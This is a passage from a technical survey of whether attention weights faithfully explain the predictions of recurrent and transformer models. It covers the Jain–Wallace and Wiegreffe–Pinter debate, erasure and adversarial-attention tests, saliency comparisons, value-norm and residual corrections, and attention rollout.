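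Another method is to ask a language model to write out the links. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini was competitive with other methods on single sentences for some language pairs, but on whole documents its alignment error rate (AER) rose to nearly 1.0 for all six pairs. Comparing hidden states also worked less well on documents, but constraining where links could fall recovered most of the lost accuracy. For one encoder, the constraints lowered average AER from 0.341 to 0.248, compared with 0.207 on single sentences. Links that a model writes on request are a new output, so even accurate ones tell us little about how it translated the text.

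## Whether attention weights explain a classifier's decision

Researchers can check a translation model's attention weights against word alignments drawn by people. They can't do this for a text classifier, because nobody has a list of correct links between the label "negative" and the words of a film review. Even so, researchers often shaded words by attention weight and presented the darkest ones as the reasons for the label. In 2019, several groups tested this practice, mostly on recurrent networks, which were then common text classifiers. They found that the weights did not reliably show which words led to a decision, though some of their tests were weaker evidence than they first seemed.

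### The classifiers

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector as it goes. Most of the classifiers in the dispute were BiLSTMs, which read the text in both directions and join the two vectors at each word. The hidden state for every word therefore depends on the whole text. As in the translation model of Bahdanau and colleagues, an attention layer adds up the hidden states h_i, each multiplied by its attention weight α_i. A final layer turns the sum s into a prediction:

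ŷ = σ(θ · s)

Here θ is a learned vector, and σ turns the score θ · s into a probability. If the task includes a second text, such as a question, that text supplies the query for the attention weights.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such models on three kinds of task. Some models classified a single text: film reviews as positive or negative (the SST and IMDb datasets), tweets by whether they mentioned a drug reaction, newsgroup posts as hockey or baseball, news as world or business, and hospital discharge summaries by whether the patient had diabetes or by type of anaemia. Others answered questions about CNN articles or short artificial stories (bAbI). The rest judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither (SNLI).

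Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explained predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither was usually true for the BiLSTMs.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

They compared attention with two other measures. One was the gradient, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to each word (they held the attention weights fixed while calculating it). The other, leave-one-out, deletes a word and records how far the prediction moves. Each measure ranks the words of a text, and Kendall's τ compares two rankings:

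τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose attention ranks four words as "waste", "sleep", "movie", "was", and the gradient ranks them as "waste", "movie", "sleep", "was". The rankings agree on the order of five of the six word pairs, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The table shows average correlations with attention. A range means that the classes had different averages.

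| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, words encoded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The last column comes from simpler models that encode each word independently of its neighbours. Attention agreed with the gradient much better in these models, which suggests that the weaker agreement in the other models is due less to attention itself than to the hidden states it weighs.

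One objection is that a long review contains many unimportant words whose order is arbitrary, and these will lower τ. Jain and Wallace reply that such noise should also have lowered the correlation between the gradient and leave-one-out. Except on SNLI, the average correlation between those two measures was more than 0.2 higher than attention's average correlation with either.

### Different weights, same prediction

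Next, they kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, recording the median change in the prediction. For one scathing review, which the model gave a 0.01 probability of being positive, the median change was 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, even when a single word had held most of the weight.

They then searched for the most different weights that would still give nearly the same prediction. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and α′, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

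JSD(α, α′) = ½ Σ_i α_i ln(α_i / m_i) + ½ Σ_i α′_i ln(α′_i / m_i)

Here m_i is the average of α_i and α′_i. The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when the two sets put weight on entirely different words. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between two words gives 0.37. For text classification, the search could change the predicted probability by at most 0.01.

Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights often found ones whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In one scathing review, the original weights favoured "waste", from "what a waste of time". The alternative weights favoured "was", and the prediction was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

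Diabetes was an exception in both tests. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, moving the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary were near-certain signs of the disease.

### Why moving the weight can change so little

To see how "was" can substitute for "waste", suppose their hidden states are (2.0, 1.0) and (2.1, 1.0), and the classifier adds the two numbers in s to get its score for "negative".

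| Weight on "waste" | Weight on "was" | s | Score | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | (2.09, 1.00) | 3.09 | 95.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | (2.01, 1.00) | 3.01 | 95.3% |

Moving weight δ from word i to word j changes s by δ(h_j − h_i), which is close to zero for any δ when the two hidden states are nearly the same. If the hidden state of "was" were (−1, 0) instead, the same swap would lower the probability from about 94% to 36%.

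Hidden states in recurrent networks tend to be similar. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of the hidden states in a text, which is 1 if they all point the same way. On IMDb it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions. When they trained a model to make its hidden states point in different directions, the IMDb figure fell to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights in such models affected the predictions much more than in ordinary models.

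They also found that attention often fell on punctuation. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. This might be sensible, because the hidden state at a full stop may contain a summary of the sentence before it, even though it looks absurd in a text shaded by attention weight.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tested this sharing of information more directly. Because the final layer is linear, the score for a text is a weighted average of the scores that its hidden states would produce on their own:

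θ · s = Σ_i α_i (θ · h_i)

Tutek and Šnajder plotted one SST sentence in which most of the hidden states, including those of neutral words, each gave nearly the same prediction alone as the whole text did. Any set of attention weights would then give roughly that prediction. When they added a penalty that kept each hidden state close to its own word's vector, shuffling the weights on IMDb lowered F1 by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 in the ordinary model. The penalty barely changed F1 before shuffling, which was 87.1 with it and 88.3 without it.

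The prediction for the scathing review may well have depended on the word "waste". Information about that word had probably spread to other positions, including "was", and the attention layer could collect it from any of them. Jain and Wallace's search therefore shows that the weight on a position is poor evidence of how much the word there mattered, not that "waste" was unimportant. The 13.4-point loss in the ordinary model also shows that the weights mattered for some texts.

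### Erasing weights until the decision flips

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested whether attention weights show which hidden states matter to the final layer, an easier question than whether they show which words matter. The classifiers had five or ten possible labels and were trained on Yahoo questions and on IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models applied attention to words, and others combined words into sentence representations and applied attention to those.

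To test a hidden state, they set its attention weight to zero, scaled up the other weights so that they again added to 1, and reran the final layer. In the sentence-level recurrent model for Yahoo, erasing the largest weight changed the label for 9.2% of texts, compared with 1.8% for a randomly chosen weight. Large weights therefore tended to matter more, but on every dataset, erasing the largest one left more than 85% of the labels unchanged, even though these models usually assigned weights to no more than ten or so sentences.

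Serrano and Smith then erased weights one after another until the label flipped. A good ranking of importance should need few erasures. They compared four orders:

- random
- from the largest attention weight to the smallest
- by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight
- by the product of that gradient and the weight

Removing attention weights from largest to smallest usually changed the label sooner than removing them in random order, but ordering them by gradient often changed it even sooner. In each of the 16 models whose encoders mixed information between words or sentences, the texts where the gradient order was faster outnumbered those where the attention order was faster by at least 1.6 to 1. Many of the word-level recurrent models kept their original label until most of the weights were removed.

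Changing the label may take many erasures even when the model relied on the sentence it weighted most heavily, because other sentences can carry the same information. A Yahoo question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that would each be enough to identify the topic, so erasing one leaves the label unchanged. Comparing erasure by attention weight with erasure by gradient avoids this problem, since both orders are tested on the same repetitive text. However, the gradient measures how the decision responds to changes in the attention weights, which is very close to what the test measures, so we would expect the gradient order to do well.

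The spread of information between words seems to explain much of this result too. The labels flipped much sooner when the encoder could see only two neighbours on either side of a word, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith connect this to the alignments in Koehn and Knowles that were off by one position, possibly also because a recurrent encoder moved information away from its original word.

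### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their experiments with altered weights. A model's attention layer and its other layers are trained together, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention layer's output and left the other layers unchanged. They had also searched for altered weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and a great many weightings of 179 hidden states produce similar scores. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that this freedom made strange weights easy to find, and that nobody had shown that a whole model would produce them.

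They ran four tests on the two-way classification tasks. The table gives F1 scores for the four datasets they used throughout. The "simple model" handles each word separately, and the "adversary" is a model they trained to have unusual attention weights.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
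| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

If a model does just as well when every word has the same weight, its attention weights can hardly explain much about its decisions. This was nearly true of the two news tasks, where equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case. The small difference weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence from those datasets, but it also means that anyone who showed users attention maps for those classifiers would have been explaining decisions with a component the task barely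 needed.

**Random seeds.** Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of each model with different random seeds to measure how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. The weights varied surprisingly little on SST. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights Jain and Wallace found for that group were less remarkable than they had seemed. This variation doesn't show that the weights were unfaithful, because two models may reach the same answer in different ways.

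**Transplanted weights.** The simple model had to use the BiLSTM's attention weights in training and testing. On all four datasets, it did better with these weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But this is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a list of important words can help a second model without describing how the first one reached its decision. The BiLSTM had also read the whole text before setting the weights, so they may pass on some of its conclusion.

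**A trained adversary.** Finally, they trained a complete model to copy the original's predictions while using different attention. For each text, its loss was

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The subscripts a and b stand for the adversary and the original model. TVD is the difference between their predicted probabilities, KL grows as their attention weights diverge, and λ sets how much the divergence counts. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method has to find one set of parameters that works for every text.

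Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to match an original classifier's predictions while attending differently. On IMDb, one model's attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, while its predictions moved by only 0.022 on average and its F1 was 0.905. On the diabetes task, a similar divergence lowered F1 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate, but that anyone hoping for a single faithful interpretation should be cautious. The IMDb result strongly supports the second point.

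The adversary's weights were usually poor guides for the simple model, as the last row of the table shows. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that ordinary attention learns something the adversary lacks. Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversarial training and found it hard to interpret. An adversary that has to copy the original model's mistakes may end up using the same patterns in the data. A high divergence also doesn't establish whether the adversary's attention is misleading or just a reasonable alternative.

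### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

By this point the two sides agreed on most of the facts, including that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction, at least on some tasks. Jain and Wallace conclude that the original weights therefore do not count as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention provides *an* explanation rather than *the* explanation, and that it is not false just because there is another.

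Jain and Wallace conceded that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but they thought a model should then highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that demanding a unique explanation is reasonable if the explanation has to show how inputs lead to outputs. They rejected this demand for explanations that only need to be plausible, which researchers would have to test on people.

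A pipeline helps to separate two questions that the dispute conflates, namely what input a component received and whether that input affected its output. Suppose a parser attaches "in Canada" to "conference", but the role labeller would have produced the same roles with the phrase attached to "fly". The record of the labeller's input is accurate, but the attachment doesn't explain why the labeller produced those roles.

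Attention weights accurately record how the model mixed its hidden states, even if other weights would have given the same result. So Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that a faithful description need not be unique. However, people who shade the word "waste" in a review to show its high attention weight usually mean that the word caused the review's label. Jain and Wallace are right that the weights alone don't support this claim. An auditor who wants to know whether a decision would have been different without some word should remove the word and rerun the classifier.

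### Why not use a method built for the purpose?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that most of this work shared an unstated aim, which was to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. Saliency methods are designed to do this, so Bastings and Filippova see no good reason to use attention instead.

Saliency methods fall into three main families. Gradient methods include the product of gradient and word vector that Ding and colleagues used for alignment. Propagation methods divide the output score among the inputs of each layer, working back to the words. Occlusion methods, such as leave-one-out, blank out a word and measure the change in the output. All three cover the whole calculation from words to prediction, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle, when each word's representation already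 contains information from other words. Gradient methods also need only about one extra line of code and one backward pass through the model.

A plain gradient can be close to zero even for an important word, because the model may already be so confident that a small change makes no difference. Integrated gradients, a popular method, deals with this by averaging gradients along a path from a neutral baseline b, such as a vector of zeros, to the real input x:

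IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1..m} ∂f(b + (k/m)(x − b)) / ∂x_i

Here f is the model's score for the predicted label, x_i is the vector of word i, and m is the number of steps along the path.

Bastings and Filippova's argument is hard to answer for the purpose they name, but it doesn't show that saliency methods are faithful. They acknowledge that blanking out a word creates a text unlike any in the training data, so the prediction may change for that reason alone. Some gradient methods have also done poorly in tests. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a test in which many saliency methods gave similar-looking maps for a properly trained image classifier and one trained on random labels.

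They cite one comparison from translation, by Ding and colleagues, but it is also weak evidence because Chen and colleagues have since extracted better alignments from attention.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, offers two replies. Models learn attention weights anyway, so it would be convenient if the weights also served as explanations, and the dispute has prompted researchers to design attention that explains better. These are reasons to continue the research, but they don't give a developer a reason to prefer ordinary attention weights today.

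### The other methods disagree too

Jain and Wallace had counted attention's weak correlation with gradients against it, which assumes that gradients are close to correct. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by comparing five importance methods with attention and with each other. The methods were integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model to many altered copies of a text), DeepLIFT (which compares a model's internal values with those for a baseline input), and two variants of SHAP, one based on integrated gradients and the other on DeepLIFT. They used a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer, trained on five datasets.

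*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives average τ values that leave out comparisons between a method and its own variant.

| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Importance methods with each other | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with importance methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In DistilBERT, the importance methods agreed with each other even less than they agreed with attention. If their rankings conflict, at most one can be close to a single correct ranking, so a low correlation between attention and any one of them is weak evidence against attention as an explanation. Neely and colleagues also doubt that a single correct ranking exists. If two words together make a contradiction, it is not clear which should rank first.

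Rank correlation can also exaggerate disagreement. For one film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation between them was only 0.01, because they ordered the less important words differently.

The argument is weaker for the models that Jain and Wallace studied. On IMDb, the BiLSTM's integrated gradients had a τ of 0.65 with LIME and 0.73 with DeepLIFT, but attention had a τ of only 0.20 to 0.25 with all five methods. When several methods that work in different ways largely agree with each other but not with attention, this is some evidence against attention, though not proof. The argument is much stronger for transformers and for tasks with two texts, where the agreement among the other methods largely disappears.

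Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the results match their intuition about the task. That would test whether an explanation is plausible, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people cannot judge faithfulness this way. The earlier version of Neely and colleagues' study more sensibly recommended diagnostic tests.

### The answer depends on the task and the model

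Bibal and colleagues found that most studies in the dispute tested only one or two tasks, which the researchers chose themselves, and used models that differed in design around the attention layer. They conclude that attention may explain a model's decisions on some tasks and not others. They rely largely on *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), in which Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues altered the attention weights of recurrent models on several kinds of task. The table shows accuracy, or BLEU for translation, and the change in points.

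| Task | Normal score | Weights shuffled after training | Equal weights in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.7 | −1.0 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | −5.1 | −0.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.0 | −41.8 |
| bAbI, one fact | 96.1 | −67.8 | −44.4 |
| Translation of image captions | 31.3 | −29.7 | −10.4 |

Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text is only a kind of gate, which lets some hidden states through more than others. With two texts, the attention weights depend on both, and the model cannot work without those weights.

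The design of the model seems to matter at least as much as the task. In the SNLI model of Vashishth and colleagues, the final layer receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence can affect the result only through the weights. Making the weights equal removes that influence, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about chance for three labels. The BiLSTM of Neely and colleagues instead passes a summary of each sentence to the final layer. On the same dataset, it scored 80.4% with equal weights and 80.7% with learned ones.

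Even when a model's answers depend on its attention weights, the weights may not identify the important words. Jain and Wallace found a correlation of only 0.23 between attention and gradients on the easiest bAbI task, where shuffling the weights ruins the answers. Vashishth and colleagues asked people whether the most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction, and Bibal and colleagues report that the judges agreed closely. But this is again evidence of plausibility, and researchers have trained models whose attention maps don't show which words the models rely on.

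The number of layers also matters. Tutek and Šnajder found that shuffling the attention weights on IMDb lowered F1 by 13.4 points with one recurrent layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, presumably because each layer spreads information further. Transformers have many more layers, each with many attention heads, and Bibal and colleagues found that few studies in the dispute dealt with multiple heads.

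A more recent example is *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examined a language model that sometimes used a word it had been told not to use. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average of 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These averages did not indicate whether the model would obey, though they were taken over all the heads in each layer and could mask differences between individual heads.

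## What attention weights leave out in transformers

Most classifiers in the 2019 dispute applied attention once, just before the final layer, but a transformer applies it in every layer. Each attention weight is also only one factor in a longer calculation. It multiplies a value vector that may be almost zero, and the model then adds the result to a vector that bypassed attention. After a few layers, every position holds information from many words. Weights are also never negative, so they don't show whether a word counted for or against the output. Researchers can correct for much of this, and corrected weights are usually a better guide to what the model used, but an auditor still has to test them by changing the input or the model.

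### Large weights on short vectors

The output of an attention head at position i is

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures a token's contribution by the length of the vector α_ij f(x_j), where α_ij is the attention weight on token j and f(x_j) is that token's value vector after the head's last matrix multiplication. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.01 contributes 0.009, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 1 contributes 0.1, about eleven times as much.

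In BERT, an encoder-only transformer trained to fill in blanked-out words, many heads put most of their weight on a separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Earlier researchers had found that changing those weights hardly affected the predictions, and suspected that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the vectors that the weights multiply and found that the separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the weights had almost no relationship with rarity (0.06). The shorter vectors of common words therefore reduce their contribution, which a map of attention weights doesn't show.

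Correcting for vector length also improved word alignments. In a German–English transformer, the correction lowered the best layer's alignment error rate from 47.7% to 41.4% for links read as the model chose each word, and from 29.8% to 25.0% for links read one step later.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights can give exactly the same output. For example, if three words have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. Such alternatives exist whenever a text has at least two more tokens than each value vector has entries (64 in BERT). When Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, the separator's peak in the middle layers disappeared. As in the 2019 dispute, however, the model might never produce the alternative weights.

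### The path around attention

Each layer adds its output to the vector it received (a residual connection), so a token's own information passes to the next layer even if attention collects nothing useful.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of each new vector comes from other tokens:

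r = ‖part from other tokens‖ / (‖part from other tokens‖ + ‖part from the token itself‖)

The answer depends heavily on what the calculation includes. RoBERTa is a later model of the same kind as BERT.

| What the calculation includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with the residual assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
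| Weights, vector lengths and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with the rescaling step that follows | 18.8% | 16.2% |

By the fullest measure, each layer of BERT keeps about four fifths of what was already at a position, though it would appear to replace nearly everything if judged by the attention weights alone. This fits BERT's training, since most of the words it reads are not masked and it only has to reproduce them. Kobayashi and colleagues found more mixing at masked positions in the middle and later layers.

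These percentages measure vector length, which is not quite the same as importance. A short vector can determine the output if later layers respond strongly to its direction. The calculation also leaves out the feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately after attention.

### Why translation models attend to empty tokens

In a translation model's decoder, the residual connection carries information about the words already translated, and cross-attention adds information from the source. If cross-attention adds almost nothing, the model has to predict the next word mainly from the translation so far. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) argue that translation models attend to nearly empty tokens to limit how much the source contributes.

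In one study, word links were extracted from the attention weights of a German–English transformer with six layers of four heads each, using 508 sentence pairs that people had aligned. Many English words were linked to the German sentence's end marker or its final full stop. The marker's value vectors were almost zero in every head, so attention to it brought in almost nothing from the source. In one of five training runs, the full stop had the near-zero value vectors instead.

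To find out what each word depended on, they added a little random noise to the vectors of all the source words, left the translated words alone, and ran the model N times:

C_S = (1/N) Σ_n (P_n − P̄)²

P_n is the probability of the next word in run n, and P̄ is the average over all runs. A large C_S means the word depended on the source. They then did the same for the words already translated and used gradients to find which of those words mattered most.

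In one of the reference translations, a speaker addresses the "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen" and wants to "begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report". "Gentlemen" depended heavily on the translation so far, especially on "ladies". "By" depended on "begin", and "for" on "thanking". The model split the name "Burtone" into "bur", "t" and "one". "Bur" depended almost entirely on the German, but "t" also depended on "bur". In most of these cases, a person could guess the next piece without seeing the source.

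Ferrando and Costa-jussà sorted the alignment errors by type. Three types were links to the end marker or final punctuation from ordinary words that had a counterpart, words without a direct translation, and the last pieces of split words. Together they made up 60.6% of the errors when links were taken from the output step, as the model predicted the word, and 38.7% when they were taken from the input step, after the model had received that word as input.

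Prepositions put over half of their attention on these tokens 49.1% of the time, compared with 24% for nouns, 12.4% for verbs and 6.8% for numbers. This fits the explanation, because a preposition can often be predicted from the English words before it, while a number has to come from the source. Determiners such as "the" (9.4%) and auxiliary verbs (4.5%) were near the bottom, so Ferrando and Costa-jussà's description of the pattern as one of function words in general is too broad.

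The evidence that empty tokens control the balance between source and translation is good but indirect. Attention weight on those tokens correlated with dependence on earlier words in the translation, and the tokens' near-zero vectors explain how the weight could cause that dependence. A stronger test would be to move the weight to other tokens and check whether the model then relies more on the source.

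### Accuracy and explanation pull apart

Links to the end tokens count as errors in AER, although they show that the model chose the word mostly by using the English words before it. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the weights on the end tokens and took the highest of the rest, AER fell from 47.7 to 39.3 at the output step and from 29.8 to 23.5 at the input step, so the correct source word had often received some weight. But the improved links no longer show that the model relied mostly on the earlier English words.

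Reading links one step later has a similar drawback. When the model chooses "gentlemen", its attention weight falls on the end marker. That is the wrong alignment, but it is a fair sign that the word came from "ladies and". One step later, the weights may well point to *Kollegen*, the matching German word. AER would count that link as correct, but by then the model is choosing the word after "gentlemen". Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore based their analysis on the links from the output step, even though those are less accurate.

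Even those links can mislead if the model is given a human translation to follow instead of generating its own. In the example, the human translation begins with "Commissioner", but the model's own began with "Mr". The model computed the first step's attention weights while predicting "Mr", so they can't explain the choice of "Commissioner".

The best links therefore depend on the purpose. To put a hyperlink on the right translated word, an engineer should read the weights one step later. To find out why the model produced a word, an auditor should use the earlier weights, computed on the model's own translation, and check them by altering the source.

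### Words mix from layer to layer

A heat map labels each position with its original word, but every layer mixes information between positions, as the recurrent classifiers did. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each hidden state in BERT. A token's median share of the hidden state at its own position fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30% of positions.

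This seems to conflict with the finding that BERT keeps about four fifths of a vector in each layer, but the two studies measured different things. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the sum of the other tokens' contributions, so opposite contributions could cancel out. Brunner and colleagues measured the sensitivity to each token separately and then added up the results, which makes the context's share larger.

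The labels still have some meaning, because a linear map trained to undo the mixing could identify the original token from 93% of the final hidden states. A hidden state can make its own token easy to identify while also containing a lot of information about other tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. The simpler one, attention rollout, first averages each layer's attention matrix W with the identity matrix I, to allow for the residual connection, and then multiplies the layers together:

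A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

R_l = A_l R_{l−1}

Suppose the position a classifier reads for its decision puts a weight of 0.9 on "was" and 0.1 on "waste" in layer 2. Averaging with the identity matrix turns these into 0.45 and 0.05, with 0.5 for the position itself. In layer 1, "was" puts 0.8 on "waste" and 0.2 on itself, which become 0.4 and 0.6, while "waste" and the decision position attend only to themselves. The rollout score is then 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.23 for "waste" and 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 for "was". These scores are nearly equal, although the raw weights in layer 2 differ by a factor of nine.

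The second method, attention flow, treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from each word to the decision. Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should use "key" and ignore "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token, measured the change in the prediction, and calculated the rank correlation between these changes and attention at each layer.

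| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Tracing attention back clearly helped here, but it helped much less for DistilBERT on film reviews, where the last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward steps. It also weights attention and the residual connection equally, which overstates attention's contribution in BERT. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states change.

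### Weights have no sign

A reviewer might write "good service" and "horrible garbage" in the same review. If a classifier calls the review negative, "horrible garbage" supports the decision and "good service" counts against it, but attention gives both a positive weight. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They removed the word or image region that an explanation ranked highest and recorded a violation if the model's confidence moved in the opposite direction from what the explanation implied.

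| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

For questions about images, the region with the most attention counted against the model's answer in four cases out of ten. Correcting for the length of value vectors doesn't solve this, because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative and so can't show whether a region supports or opposes the answer. Multiplying each weight by its gradient removed most of these mismatches.

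The test probably slightly favors the last method, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing a word, one of which sets the word's attention weights to zero, and the product of weight and gradient directly estimates how that changes the output. They also found more violations in models with more layers.

### What other explanation methods add

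Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out mathematically how attention relates to two other kinds of explanation. They studied a classifier with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. With a single head, its score is

f = Σ_t α_t (w · v_t)

Word t adds α_t (w · v_t) to the score, where α_t is the word's attention weight, v_t is its value vector, and w is the final layer's weight vector. If w · v_t is zero, the word adds nothing however much attention it gets, and if w · v_t is negative, more attention lowers the score.

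LIME, which removes words at random and fits a simple model to the results, gives a word that occurs once a score of about

1.5 × [α_t (w · v_t) − α′_t (w · v′_t)]

The symbols with a prime belong to the placeholder that replaces the word. LIME therefore compares the word's real contribution with the placeholder's, which means that the choice of placeholder affects the explanation. The gradient for a word has two parts:

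α_t W_vᵀ w + (α_t / √d) [w · (v_t − v̄)] W_kᵀ q

W_v produces the values, W_k produces the keys, q is the query, d is the key dimension, and v̄ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors. The first term reflects a change in the information the word supplies, and the second reflects a change in how attention is distributed. Both methods include the final layer, which attention weights leave out.

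Lopardo and colleagues' main result is that LIME and gradients capture information about the prediction that attention weights alone lack. In one example, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word in a review, but no other method did. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as negative. The formulas are for a single layer without residual connections, and LIME's is an approximation for long texts. Lopardo and colleagues warn that errors could build up in deeper models, and they consider none of the methods entirely satisfactory.

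### Changing attention in decoder-only models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether giving some words more attention improves a language model's use of context. They chose articles, prepositions and punctuation, which might relay information along a sentence. In every layer and head, they added a bonus to the score of each such token before the softmax:

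A′ = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k + B)

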